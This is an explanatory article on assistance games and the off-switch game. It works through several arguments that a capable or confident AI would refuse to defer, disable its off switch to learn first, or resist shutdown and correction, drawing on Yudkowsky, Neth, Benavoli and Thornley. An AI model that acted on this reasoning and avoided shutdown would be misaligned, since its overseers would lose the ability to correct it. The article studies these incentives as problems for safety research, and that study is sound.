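# Why assistance games may fail with many agents or with machines far more capable than their overseers

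## What an assistance game is and what it promises

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without a full description of what the person wants. The human and the machine act in the same world and share one payoff, which measures how well things turn out for the human. At the start, only the human knows how the payoff depends on what happens. The machine has to learn this from the human's behaviour while also being of some use. Papers usually call the machine "the robot", but "assistant" covers more cases, since the machine may be a booking program or a mechanical arm. The human it serves is called its principal.

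The assistance game was proposed in response to a criticism of how AI systems are usually built. People write down an objective and the machine optimises it, an approach that Russell (2019) calls the standard model in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers by a Berkeley computer scientist. But people write objectives badly. If designers reward a vacuum-cleaning robot for each act of cleaning up dirt, its best plan is to keep dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. When the machine is weak, its owner notices the problem, switches it off and fixes the objective. A more capable machine has a reason to prevent the fix, because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off.

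Russell proposes three principles in place of the standard model: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. "Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, and "behaviour" is just as broad. In a later essay, *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) counts commands, requests, permissions and even inaction as evidence. An assistance game turns the three principles into a problem one can solve on paper or on a computer.

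### Where the idea came from

Assistance games grew partly out of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique from around 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces behaviour that earns a given reward, while the inverse method takes observed behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. This seems to offer a simple approach to alignment, in which a machine watches people, infers what they want, and then acts on it.

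Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in that approach. The first is that a machine that watches someone in the morning may infer a desire for coffee and adopt it as its own. This is easy to repair by giving the machine the goal of increasing the human's reward instead. The second, more serious flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if alone, doing the task as efficiently as possible. But making coffee efficiently in front of a passive observer is a poor way to teach anyone to make it. A person who wanted help would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and the learner would ask what the odd button does. The assumption that the person acts as if alone rules out both the teaching and the questions.

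Assistance games also grew out of earlier work on intelligent assistants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues had in mind tools that organise office work or help people with dementia. Their software observes a person with a goal, estimates the goal and picks actions that reduce the overall cost of reaching it. They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the current situation, in this case the person's goal. In a longer 2014 version, Fern and colleagues called this special case a hidden-goal MDP and proved that choosing the best help is computationally very hard, even when every action has a predictable effect.

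Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment and had the software predict the person's habits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who can change behaviour to account for the machine's learning. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Russell's book made "assistance game" the general name, and *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes CIRL as the base case of the wider family.

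### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the game as a list of ingredients:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world. Both players see the current state s.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the assistant (the superscript R stands for "robot").
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
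- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one. It fixes what the human wants, it never changes, and only the human observes it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for one step. Both players receive this same number.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

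Play starts with a random draw of the first state and θ from P₀. At each step the players act, each sees what the other did, both collect the reward, and the world moves to its next state. In the original version they act at the same moment. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use a version in which the human moves first and the assistant responds within the same step. In either version the aim is to make the expected total

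E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

as large as possible. A policy is a rule that tells a player what to do in every situation that may arise. The pair of policies that achieves the highest expected total is the optimal policy pair.

Finding an optimal policy pair is hard, but easier in CIRL than in a general cooperative game with hidden information. In the general game, each player has a private history that the other must reason about, so the amount of computation grows very quickly. In CIRL the only private fact is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this reduces the game to a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends on the history only through the current state and the assistant's belief about θ, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the possible values.

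The proof treats the two players as a team that can agree on a joint plan before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this infeasible in reality, since nobody programs the human. Exact solutions are also still impractical for most problems. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe them as intractable to compute while the assistant is running, and they introduce a special class of games that don't require the full calculation. The optimal policy pair is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the two players could achieve together.

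### Why the human teaches and the assistant learns

Teaching and learning arise because a better-informed assistant leads to a higher shared payoff, even though the definition doesn't reward either directly. A small example from the 2016 paper, which Russell's book retells with a human called Harriet, shows how this works.

Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

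Suppose θ is 0.49. Working alone, Harriet would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. If the assistant sees her make two staples, it concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90 more, which brings the total value to 92 × 0.51, or 46.92. If it sees her make one of each, it makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51. Making one of each therefore lowers the value of Harriet's own move by 0.02 but raises the value of the assistant's by about 4.

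The same arithmetic gives the whole solution. Making two staples is worth 92(1 − θ) in total, making one of each is worth 51, and the two are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the other boundary is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values Harriet makes one of each, although a person working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Her three possible moves act as a small code, which the assistant can read because it can solve the same game. The assistant never learns θ exactly, but it learns enough to act as it would if it knew θ, except in two narrow ranges next to the boundaries.

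Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then acted alone on what it had inferred. They compared a demonstrator who maximised reward with one who chose an instructive route, over 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. The reward-maximising demonstrator drove straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive demonstrator visited both good areas and led to better results on all three measures, including regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ. No people took part, so the experiment shows that teaching helps in this game but not whether real users teach this way.

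To learn from behaviour at all, the assistant needs a human model: an assumption about how preferences produce actions. The most common one makes the human Boltzmann-rational. If Q(s, a; θ) is the long-run value of action a in state s, the probability that the human chooses a is proportional to

exp(β Q(s, a; θ)).

When β is 0, the human picks at random. As β grows, mistakes become rarer, and the worst ones decline fastest. With two options whose values differ by 1, the human takes the better one about 73 percent of the time at β = 1 and about 99 percent of the time at β = 5. (Some papers, including the one on the off-switch game below, define β the other way round, with 0 for a perfect chooser.) In the grid experiment, the robot learned best when it expected moderate noise. It could learn nothing from behaviour it assumed was random, and when it assumed the human was perfect, too many values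 of θ predicted the same route.

Whether the assistant expects teaching can matter more than how rational it thinks the human is. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a game in which a human and an assistant take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point a human who wants shape A, and who ignores the assistant, can usefully place the next block only at the side. A human who wants shape B could place it at the side or on top, and either would do. Let b be the assistant's prior probability for A. When it sees a block go to the side, Bayes' rule gives it a new probability of

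b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b),

even if it assumes that the human never errs. With b at one quarter, the result is 0.4. The assistant still thinks B more likely and finishes B, and if the human tries the top placement instead, it finishes B as well. For any b below one third the human has no move that gets shape A built. An assistant that expects teaching reasons differently. A human who wanted B would have chosen the clearer move, on top, so a block at the side must mean A.

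The assistant has its own reasons to seek information. While it can still get evidence, a question or a trial run may change what it does later, and this gives the question a value that can be calculated. Letting the human approve or stop a plan is one such question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once no further evidence can arrive, the assistant does best to act on the average of its belief. If it has narrowed θ to between 0 and one third, with all values equally likely, it acts as though θ were one sixth, and its remaining uncertainty doesn't affect its choice.

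### The off-switch game

Researchers call an assistant corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by humans. The term goes back to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, lecture slides on their work, Nalisnick describes a corrigible agent as one that preserves its programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down and has no incentive to resist them. Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine corrigible by adjusting its utility function, the numerical scale on which it ranks outcomes. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this approach at best produced a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. The game in that paper gives the assistant a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

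The assistant has a plan but is unsure of its value to the human, U. It can carry out the plan at once, which may involve disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the assistant off.

Russell illustrates the game with an assistant that could book Harriet into an expensive hotel. It does not know how she weighs comfort against price, so it treats every net value between −40 and +60 as equally likely.

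| Assistant's move | Result if Harriet likes the plan | Result if she dislikes it | Average in the hotel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | U | U | +10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to Harriet | U | 0 | +18 |

If the assistant could only book or switch off, it would book, and 40 percent of the time Harriet would be worse off. Suppose instead that it defers to Harriet and she always decides correctly. With probability 0.6 the booking is good for her and she approves it, and the average value of an approved booking is 30. With probability 0.4 it is bad and she refuses it, so the value is 0. The expected value of deferring is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

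The integrals show where the extra 8 comes from. The range is 100 wide, so the probability density is 1/100 throughout, and

EU(book) = ∫₋₄₀⁶⁰ (u/100) du = (60² − 40²)/200 = 10

EU(defer) = ∫₋₄₀⁰ (0/100) du + ∫₀⁶⁰ (u/100) du = 60²/200 = 18.

Deferring replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the positive ones alone. The same holds for any prior, whatever its shape, so deferring to a human who decides correctly is never worse than acting. It is never worse than switching off either, since what remains cannot be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the advantage over the better of the other two moves as

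Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) },

which for the hotel is min{18, 8} = 8. If the assistant gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive, and deference is the uniquely best move.

Deference also helps an over-cautious assistant. If the range instead runs from −60 to +40, the average booking is worth −10, so an assistant that could not ask would switch itself off. Deferring is worth 8, because Harriet allows the bookings she likes.

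The assistant's incentive to defer shrinks as its confidence grows. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which the booking's value to Harriet ranges from −10 to +90, and the assistant is 90 percent sure that she will be pleased. Booking at once is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5, so the theorem still holds, but only by half a unit. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the assistant more doubtful than the evidence warrants strengthened the incentive to defer but made the assistant less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose among.

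This works only if Harriet's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would be worth some fraction of the plan's average value, which can never beat the better of acting and switching off. Her use of the switch provides information because her choice is linked to her interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a classic theorem that free evidence never makes a rational decision-maker's prospects worse.

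Neth objects that the comparison is inexact, because someone who learns Harriet's opinion can still overrule it, whereas an assistant that defers to her cannot. The difference does not matter if Harriet is never wrong, because the assistant would never want to overrule her. Neth adds that the theorem on information requires a decision-maker who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine could at best approximate it. This second objection is about how to build the assistant, so it would apply even if humans were perfect.

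### The assumptions behind the promise

Russell says that, under certain assumptions about the prior, an assistant that solves the game has non-negative value for the human, has a non-negative incentive to let the human switch it off, and tends to leave alone the parts of the world whose value to the human it does not know. These properties are attractive however capable the machine is, because none of them requires the human to outwit or overpower it.

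Russell warns in his book that a proof of safety may succeed only because its assumptions are unrealistically strong. The results for the basic game, and for the off switch in particular, depend on the following assumptions.

- There is one human. With several, "the human's payoff" no longer names a single thing to maximise.
- There is one assistant, so no other machine acts on the same world or answers to someone else.
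- The payoffs are identical. The assistant places no value of its own on staying switched on, or on any other outcome, beyond its value to the human.
- θ is fixed. The assistant can find out what the human wants but cannot change it, and a proposal does not alter the preference that it is meant to test.
- The human decides well. Harriet approves every booking that is good for her and refuses every one that is bad.
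- The human knows what the assistant knows. Harriet can judge the booking only if she knows as much as the assistant does about the hotel, its price and whatever else bears on U.
- Feedback is free. Once asking costs Harriet time, an assistant that is nearly sure of the answer does better not to ask.
- The human model is correct, and the prior gives some probability to the true θ. Otherwise the assistant can draw the wrong lesson from perfectly good behaviour.

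Each of the cases that follow drops one or more of these assumptions.

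## Deference that ends once the assistant has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the assistant defers because it does not know what its plan is worth to the human. But it also learns from what the human does, so its uncertainty shrinks as it works. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, sets out what the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks follows from this. Once the assistant has learned all it can from observing people, it is "fully updated". It then has no further reason to accept correction, and it acts on its own estimate of what they want.

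This is consistent with the off-switch theorem, which concerns a human who never decides wrongly. A fully informed assistant neither gains nor loses by deferring to such a human, but it loses something each time it defers to a mistaken decision.

### A human who sometimes errs

Take Russell's hotel example again, in which the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to Harriet, and suppose that she now gives the wrong answer with probability p. (The figures below extend Russell's example and are not a published result.) She approves only a share 1 − p of the good bookings, which contribute 18 when she approves all of them. She also lets through a share p of the bad ones, which would contribute −8 if she approved them all. Deferring is therefore worth

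18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p.

Booking at once is worth 10, so the assistant defers only if p is below 8/26, or about 31 percent. Suppose the assistant then learns more about Harriet while its average estimate stays at 10.

| Values the assistant thinks possible | Book at once | Defer to Harriet | Defers only if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 − 26p | 31% |
| −10 to +30 | 10 | 11.25 − 12.5p | 10% |
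| +5 to +15 | 10 | 10 − 10p | 0% |

The same rule applies to all three rows. Let G be the probability that the plan is good times its average value when it is good, and let L be the probability that it is bad times its average loss when it is bad. For a plan that looks good on average, the assistant defers only if p is below L/(G + L). As the assistant rules out bad cases, L shrinks and this limit falls. In the last row, the assistant has ruled out every negative value, so L is zero and it no longer defers to anyone who might wrongly refuse, even though it still does not know what the booking is worth.

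Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version in their original paper on the game. If the assistant is certain of the plan's value, deferring is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. For an assistant whose belief follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they write the advantage of deferring as

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how strongly her decision responds to the plan's value. C is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because her interventions depend on the plan's value, and this gain disappears as σ² goes to zero. The second is what it would lose if she intervened at random. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information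 about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

A constant error rate somewhat understates the value of deferring to Harriet, since people tend to err when little is at stake. If she is instead Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, she gets about 14 percent of the original hotel decisions wrong, but most of these are close calls, and deferring is worth about 16.5. If the same share of errors fell at random, it would be worth about 14.4. Deferring therefore remains worthwhile at higher error rates than the table suggests, as long as the assistant's belief is wide. Modeling her errors this way makes no difference in the last row, where every refusal is a mistake.

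An assistant has less reason to defer when it is more capable than its overseer. It learns more from the same evidence, so its uncertainty shrinks sooner. Its plans are also harder to judge, so the overseer's error rate rises relative to the assistant's, even if she is as good as ever at judging hotels. She may also lack facts that the assistant has, which is a separate reason for it not to defer. The conditions for deference hold best when the assistant is weak and its overseer is competent, but she could probably switch off such an assistant even if it didn't defer.

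### Learning first and deciding later

So far the assistant has had only the three moves of the original game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant in their model can learn about the human's preferences only from her use of the switch. If it had other sources of information, they write, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

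In the hotel example, this fourth move can be better than deferring. Suppose the assistant can discover exactly what the booking is worth by studying Harriet's past trips, at a cost of c. Learning and then deciding is worth 18 − c, while deferring is worth 18 − 26p. If Harriet errs 5 percent of the time, deferring is worth 16.7, well above the 10 for booking at once. But investigating, and then overriding her if necessary, is worth even more if the investigation costs less than 1.3. In that case the assistant declines to defer before it has learned anything, because it expects to learn what the booking is worth.

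Arbital's example is about shutting down a machine much more powerful than its overseers. The machine assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, being the right one. No single outcome does well on all three. The machine believes that the humans know which is right, and that if left to themselves they would achieve something fairly good by that standard.

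The machine starts to optimise U₁ and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ was wrong and now splits its belief equally between U₂ and U₃. It could carry on regardless, bet on one of the two remaining functions, pursue a compromise between them, or let the humans shut it down. Shutdown beats the compromise if

½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃) > ½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m),

where v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes the humans would reach in the two cases and m is the machine's compromise. To put illustrative numbers on this, let the machine score 100 if it optimises the right function and 0 if it optimises the wrong one. Let the compromise score 40 either way, and let the humans score 60. A bet is then worth 50, and shutdown is the best of these options at 60, even though the humans are much less able than the machine. This is the case for getting corrigibility out of uncertainty, and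 up to this point it works.

Arbital then adds another option. The machine can avoid being shut down, gather evidence until it knows whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and optimise that one. This is worth 100 minus the utility lost in finding out, so it beats shutdown unless that loss is very large. The machine had reason to defer to the humans because of what they knew, but it can learn this itself and then no longer needs them.

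A machine that expects to know the right answer next year, and to be better than people at acting on it, already has a reason to avoid shutdown today, because shutdown would prevent it from learning that answer and acting on it. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be as corrigible, or as incorrigible, as one that had started with its final utility function. If so, its early uncertainty offers no protection.

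This fits a more general theorem by Elliott Thornley, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates. The theorem concerns agents whose preferences are transitive, stay the same whatever options are available, and depend only on what results from their choice, not on whether someone has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. Uncertainty about human preferences can change which result the agent prefers, as it did before Arbital added the extra option, but it does not exempt the agent from the theorem.

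Designers would have trouble preserving deference by keeping the machine uncertain. Arbital considers making the machine believe that it cannot learn which function is right. But the machine defers only if it believes that people act differently depending on which function is right, and in that case it can learn by watching them. If people would act the same way whichever function was right, their actions must serve all the candidate functions reasonably well, and a more capable machine could probably find actions that serve them all better. Building in a question that no observation could settle doesn't help either, because the machine would average over the possible answers, as in the original results on assistance games, and treat the average as a fixed objective.

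Once the machine has seen all the evidence, people have little need to correct it if its utility function is close to what they really value. If the function is far from what they value, they need to correct the machine and it has a reason to resist correction, including any attempt to edit the prior that led to that function. The Arbital article suggests that a solution would require a machine that believes its own reasoning about values will go wrong, even after it has allowed for that belief. Nobody had a formal proposal for such a machine when the article appeared.

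### Uncertain assistants that still do not defer

While Yudkowsky's argument is about an assistant that has learned a great deal or expects to, Neth gives two reasons why an assistant that is still uncertain might refuse to defer.

An assistant may not value information, since the theorem that free information never hurts does not cover every kind of agent. Designers might reasonably want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that works with ranges of probabilities when the evidence is thin. Both kinds of machine sometimes do better, by their own standards, if they avoid evidence that might mislead them. And an assistant that gives any probability to a fault in its own updating will face some situation in which it should turn down free information. Neth thinks an advanced assistant would give such a fault some probability, because it would know that it is a physical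 system that can go wrong.

The other reason, which applies even to a perfect Bayesian, is that Harriet's answer may not reflect what she wants. The assistant may have misheard her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Neth's confident assistant believes the booking is worth between −10 and +90, and deferring is worth only half a unit more than booking at once. If Harriet's answer is misleading with probability ε, the value of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41ε, and the assistant stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent.

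At an error rate of 2 percent, an assistant that was free to ask Harriet and then choose would book the hotel even if she refused. By Bayes' rule, her refusal would make it about 84 percent sure that she dislikes the hotel. But she loses only 5 on average if she dislikes it and gains 45 if she does not, so the booking is still worth almost 3.

Neth agrees that the assistant may do this if its prior, which makes a mistaken refusal fairly likely, is reasonable. But people turned to the off-switch game because they could not write down their preferences correctly, and it seemed to promise deference however badly they had done so. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard. Neth returns to Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An assistant that is confident in the plan and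 slightly doubts what people tell it goes ahead without asking.

For any non-zero rate of misleading answers, Neth can construct a prior so confident that the assistant stops deferring. This disproves the guarantee, but it doesn't show how often real assistants would fail to defer. Neth replies that people often give misleading signals, and that one failure could be enough if its effects were irreversible.

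### Deference as a signalling game

An assistant has to learn preferences from choices, but the original off-switch game omits this step. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) confirmed in a more formal setting that an assistant has less incentive to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* that the 2017 version treats an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and that its assistant never learns her preferences.

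In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human first sends the assistant a list of choices she has made between pairs of options, and the assistant uses it to estimate her utility function. The assistant then considers a change to the status quo, which it can make at once, drop, or put to her. If it asks her, she compares the change with the status quo. Her judgement includes some random noise, so she is most likely to err when the two are nearly as good as each other. The researchers proved four results.

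| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant has no uncertainty | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| Assistant is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Depends on how uncertain it is and how noisy she is |

An assistant that is certain which option is better expects a worse outcome from deferring to a fallible human. The human picks that option with a probability below 1, so the expected value of deferring is a weighted average of the two options' values, which is lower than the value of the better option. The proof doesn't assume that the assistant is right, so the result also holds for an assistant that is certain and wrong.

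Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three others that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes deferred, and they differed little from one another. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against building assistants on models that give a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty, as standard neural networks do. They also advise against penalizing the assistant for asking, because an assistant without uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfect human.

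These results do not answer Yudkowsky's argument. In them, an assistant defers to a fallible human only if it is uncertain, and more evidence reduces uncertainty. An assistant would still have plenty of doubt after seeing thirty noisy choices, but much less after watching someone for years.

In a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon identify a way in which people can look less rational than they are. A person may care about two things without having a fixed rate of exchange between them. For example, a shop employee deciding on a refund might care about both the money and the returns policy. If she must always choose, she may weigh the two slightly differently each time and sometimes reverse herself. This looks like noise to the assistant, and the noise is greatest where her two concerns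 conflict. An assistant that is certain of her preferences then has no reason to defer to her, although she has made no mistake. AI companies usually train language models on forced choices of this kind between two answers, so the researchers consider the current procedure flawed from the start.

One proposed remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the assistant learn several utility functions at once. Deferring to a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives, as before. But this only helps when the human's choices looked like errors and were not. When the human really does err and the assistant is certain of what the human wants, deferring is still worse than not deferring.

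For shutdown itself they propose something stronger, a lexicographic ordering. The assistant compares its options first on whether they comply with a shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no amount of unfinished work can outweigh an instruction to stop. The alternative is a bonus for obeying, but a finite bonus would have to exceed anything the assistant could gain by carrying on, and that amount grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks negligible and the assistant useless.

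This priority does not come from uncertainty, so it does not weaken as the assistant learns. The drawback is that the assistant also obeys mistaken shutdowns, so its obedience no longer follows from its estimate of what is good for the human. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to implement the ordering. They also do not model time, and they cite Thornley's observation that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the shutdown button later.

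### The replies, and what each side has to assume

Some defenders of assistance games accept that a fully updated assistant would refuse some shutdowns but deny that this is a failure. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, but parents who cared only about the toddler's good would not grant the wish. If the assistant has the right human model and the right set of possible preferences, any shutdown it refuses would have harmed the human. These defenders are also not alarmed that the assistant ends up optimising a fixed objective. In their view, fixed objectives are dangerous because people have to specify so much and get some of it wrong, whereas the assistant would have collected that information first.

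A superintelligent assistant would also keep gathering information about what people want for a very long time. Suppose it could expect to shape a future lasting a billion years. Another thousand years of study would take up one millionth of that future, so the delay would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that followed. Such an assistant would be unlikely to rush into something irreversible while unsure whether people would welcome it. This is a serious reply to the worry that a machine would ask one question and then take over. But the argument assumes that the assistant values the distant future almost as much as the present, that no rival might act first, and that further study leads towards the truth, which it may not do if the assistant's model of humans is wrong.

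Another reply is that Arbital's example rules out the truth from the start. People really want V, but V is not among the three functions the machine considers, so the machine gives it a probability of zero. If V were included and the machine were well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities matched how often it turned out to be right, then people probably would be better off with it running whenever it predicted that they would be. On this reading, the argument mixes two other problems, a prior that excludes the truth and the difficulty of building machines that are both powerful and well calibrated. Competition may favour machines that act effectively over machines that are well calibrated.

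Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) put the dispute to both sides, Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI. Alexander illustrates MIRI's argument with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to shut it down by appealing to its uncertainty about the colour, it asks them what their favourite is, learns that it is red, and carries on making red paperclips. Its uncertainty leads it to learn from people, but only about something that does not matter to them.

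Russell replied that a machine could be this certain about paperclips only if someone had given it a prior that ruled out everything else. He also argued that "keep observing" is itself a plan, so the off-switch result applies to it, and the assistant should ask permission to observe unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless. A small error in the prior need not be disastrous. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes another whose pursuit would give people 99.9 percent of the attainable value, they would probably still do far better than on their own.

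The argument about observing weakens as the human becomes less reliable. If the assistant expects her to refuse a useful investigation by mistake, it faces the same calculation as in the hotel example and may choose not to ask.

Yudkowsky answered that the assistant can stop learning while it is still uncertain, once further evidence is no longer worth gathering. It then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs about human values. Yudkowsky expects that, for any learning rule people currently know how to state, this average would be so far from human values that acting on it would destroy everything people care about. A machine with a perfect rule would not need correction, but if the designers had left out one line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

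MIRI's conclusion therefore requires that the assistant learns seriously wrong values, trusts them, and can resist correction. CHAI's conclusion requires that the assistant's prior includes the true values or others that would be nearly as good to pursue, that its model of humans interprets their behaviour correctly, and that it learns enough before acting irreversibly. Alexander declines to say who is right, but says the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that cannot be corrected. Russell's replies hold unless this could happen, in which case Yudkowsky's do.

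Neither side's mathematics settles that question. But CHAI's side has more to prove than the off-switch theorem first suggested, because the theorem seemed to show that a machine could be safe even if its designers had got human preferences wrong. When the human is fallible and the assistant is capable, the theorem supports safety mainly if the designers' prior and human model are already good enough. Designers with such a prior could update it on evidence about people before giving the machine any power to act, and inspect what the machine had learned.

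An assistant that knew human preferences exactly could still have reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might lack some fact about the world that the human has, and so choose a course she knows to be disastrous. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that machines have an incentive to weaken human control, but the argument applies only to a machine that sees no value in being overruled, either as evidence about its goal or as a correction of its mistakes in pursuing it. A machine that expected its overseers to catch such mistakes would have a reason to keep them in charge even after it had nothing left to learn about their wishes. That reason also weakens as the machine becomes more competent than the people checking it.

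Both sides were also discussing a machine that assigns explicit probabilities to what people might want. MIRI's other objection was that nobody knows how to give such beliefs to a system trained by deep learning, whose designers shape its behaviour but do not write its reasoning. Russell accepted this for systems based purely on deep learning, but replied that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

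## An assistant with a wrong model of the human

Russell's replies to Yudkowsky depend on the assistant's model of the human interpreting behaviour correctly, but every such model in use is a simplification. Some errors in the model make the assistant less helpful, while others make it certain of the wrong preferences, which leaves it no reason to listen when people object.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

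Suppose Harriet turns down a hotel. She may dislike it, she may have misjudged a hotel she would have enjoyed, or she may refuse every hotel out of habit and not care either way. An assistant cannot tell which explanation is right by watching her refuse more hotels, because all three predict more refusals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this problem as a theorem. They divide a person into a reward function R, which fixes what the person wants, and a planner p, which converts a reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore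 rules out no reward function. More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly.

When many explanations fit the evidence, the usual advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. This does penalise some strange explanations, such as a long list of arbitrary desires with an equally long list of mistakes that happen to hide them. But it does not remove these four:

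| Planner | Reward function | What the assistant would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Produces Harriet's behaviour whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She cares about nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is never wrong |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is always wrong |
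| Her real planner with its sign reversed | Her real reward with its sign reversed | She wants the opposite of what she wants |

A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward. Other short programs can turn the policy into each of the first three pairs, so these pairs are never much more complex than the simplest one that fits. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so the last pair is about as simple as the truth. (Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and the result covers languages in which these operations are short.)

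Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is more complex than the first three pairs because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the argument is right, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. The result about reversed signs does not depend on this argument.

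The assistant needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it cannot get from observation. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational. Boltzmann-rationality is one such assumption, and it is sufficient if true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain that a learner that correctly assumes it will find a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the real one.

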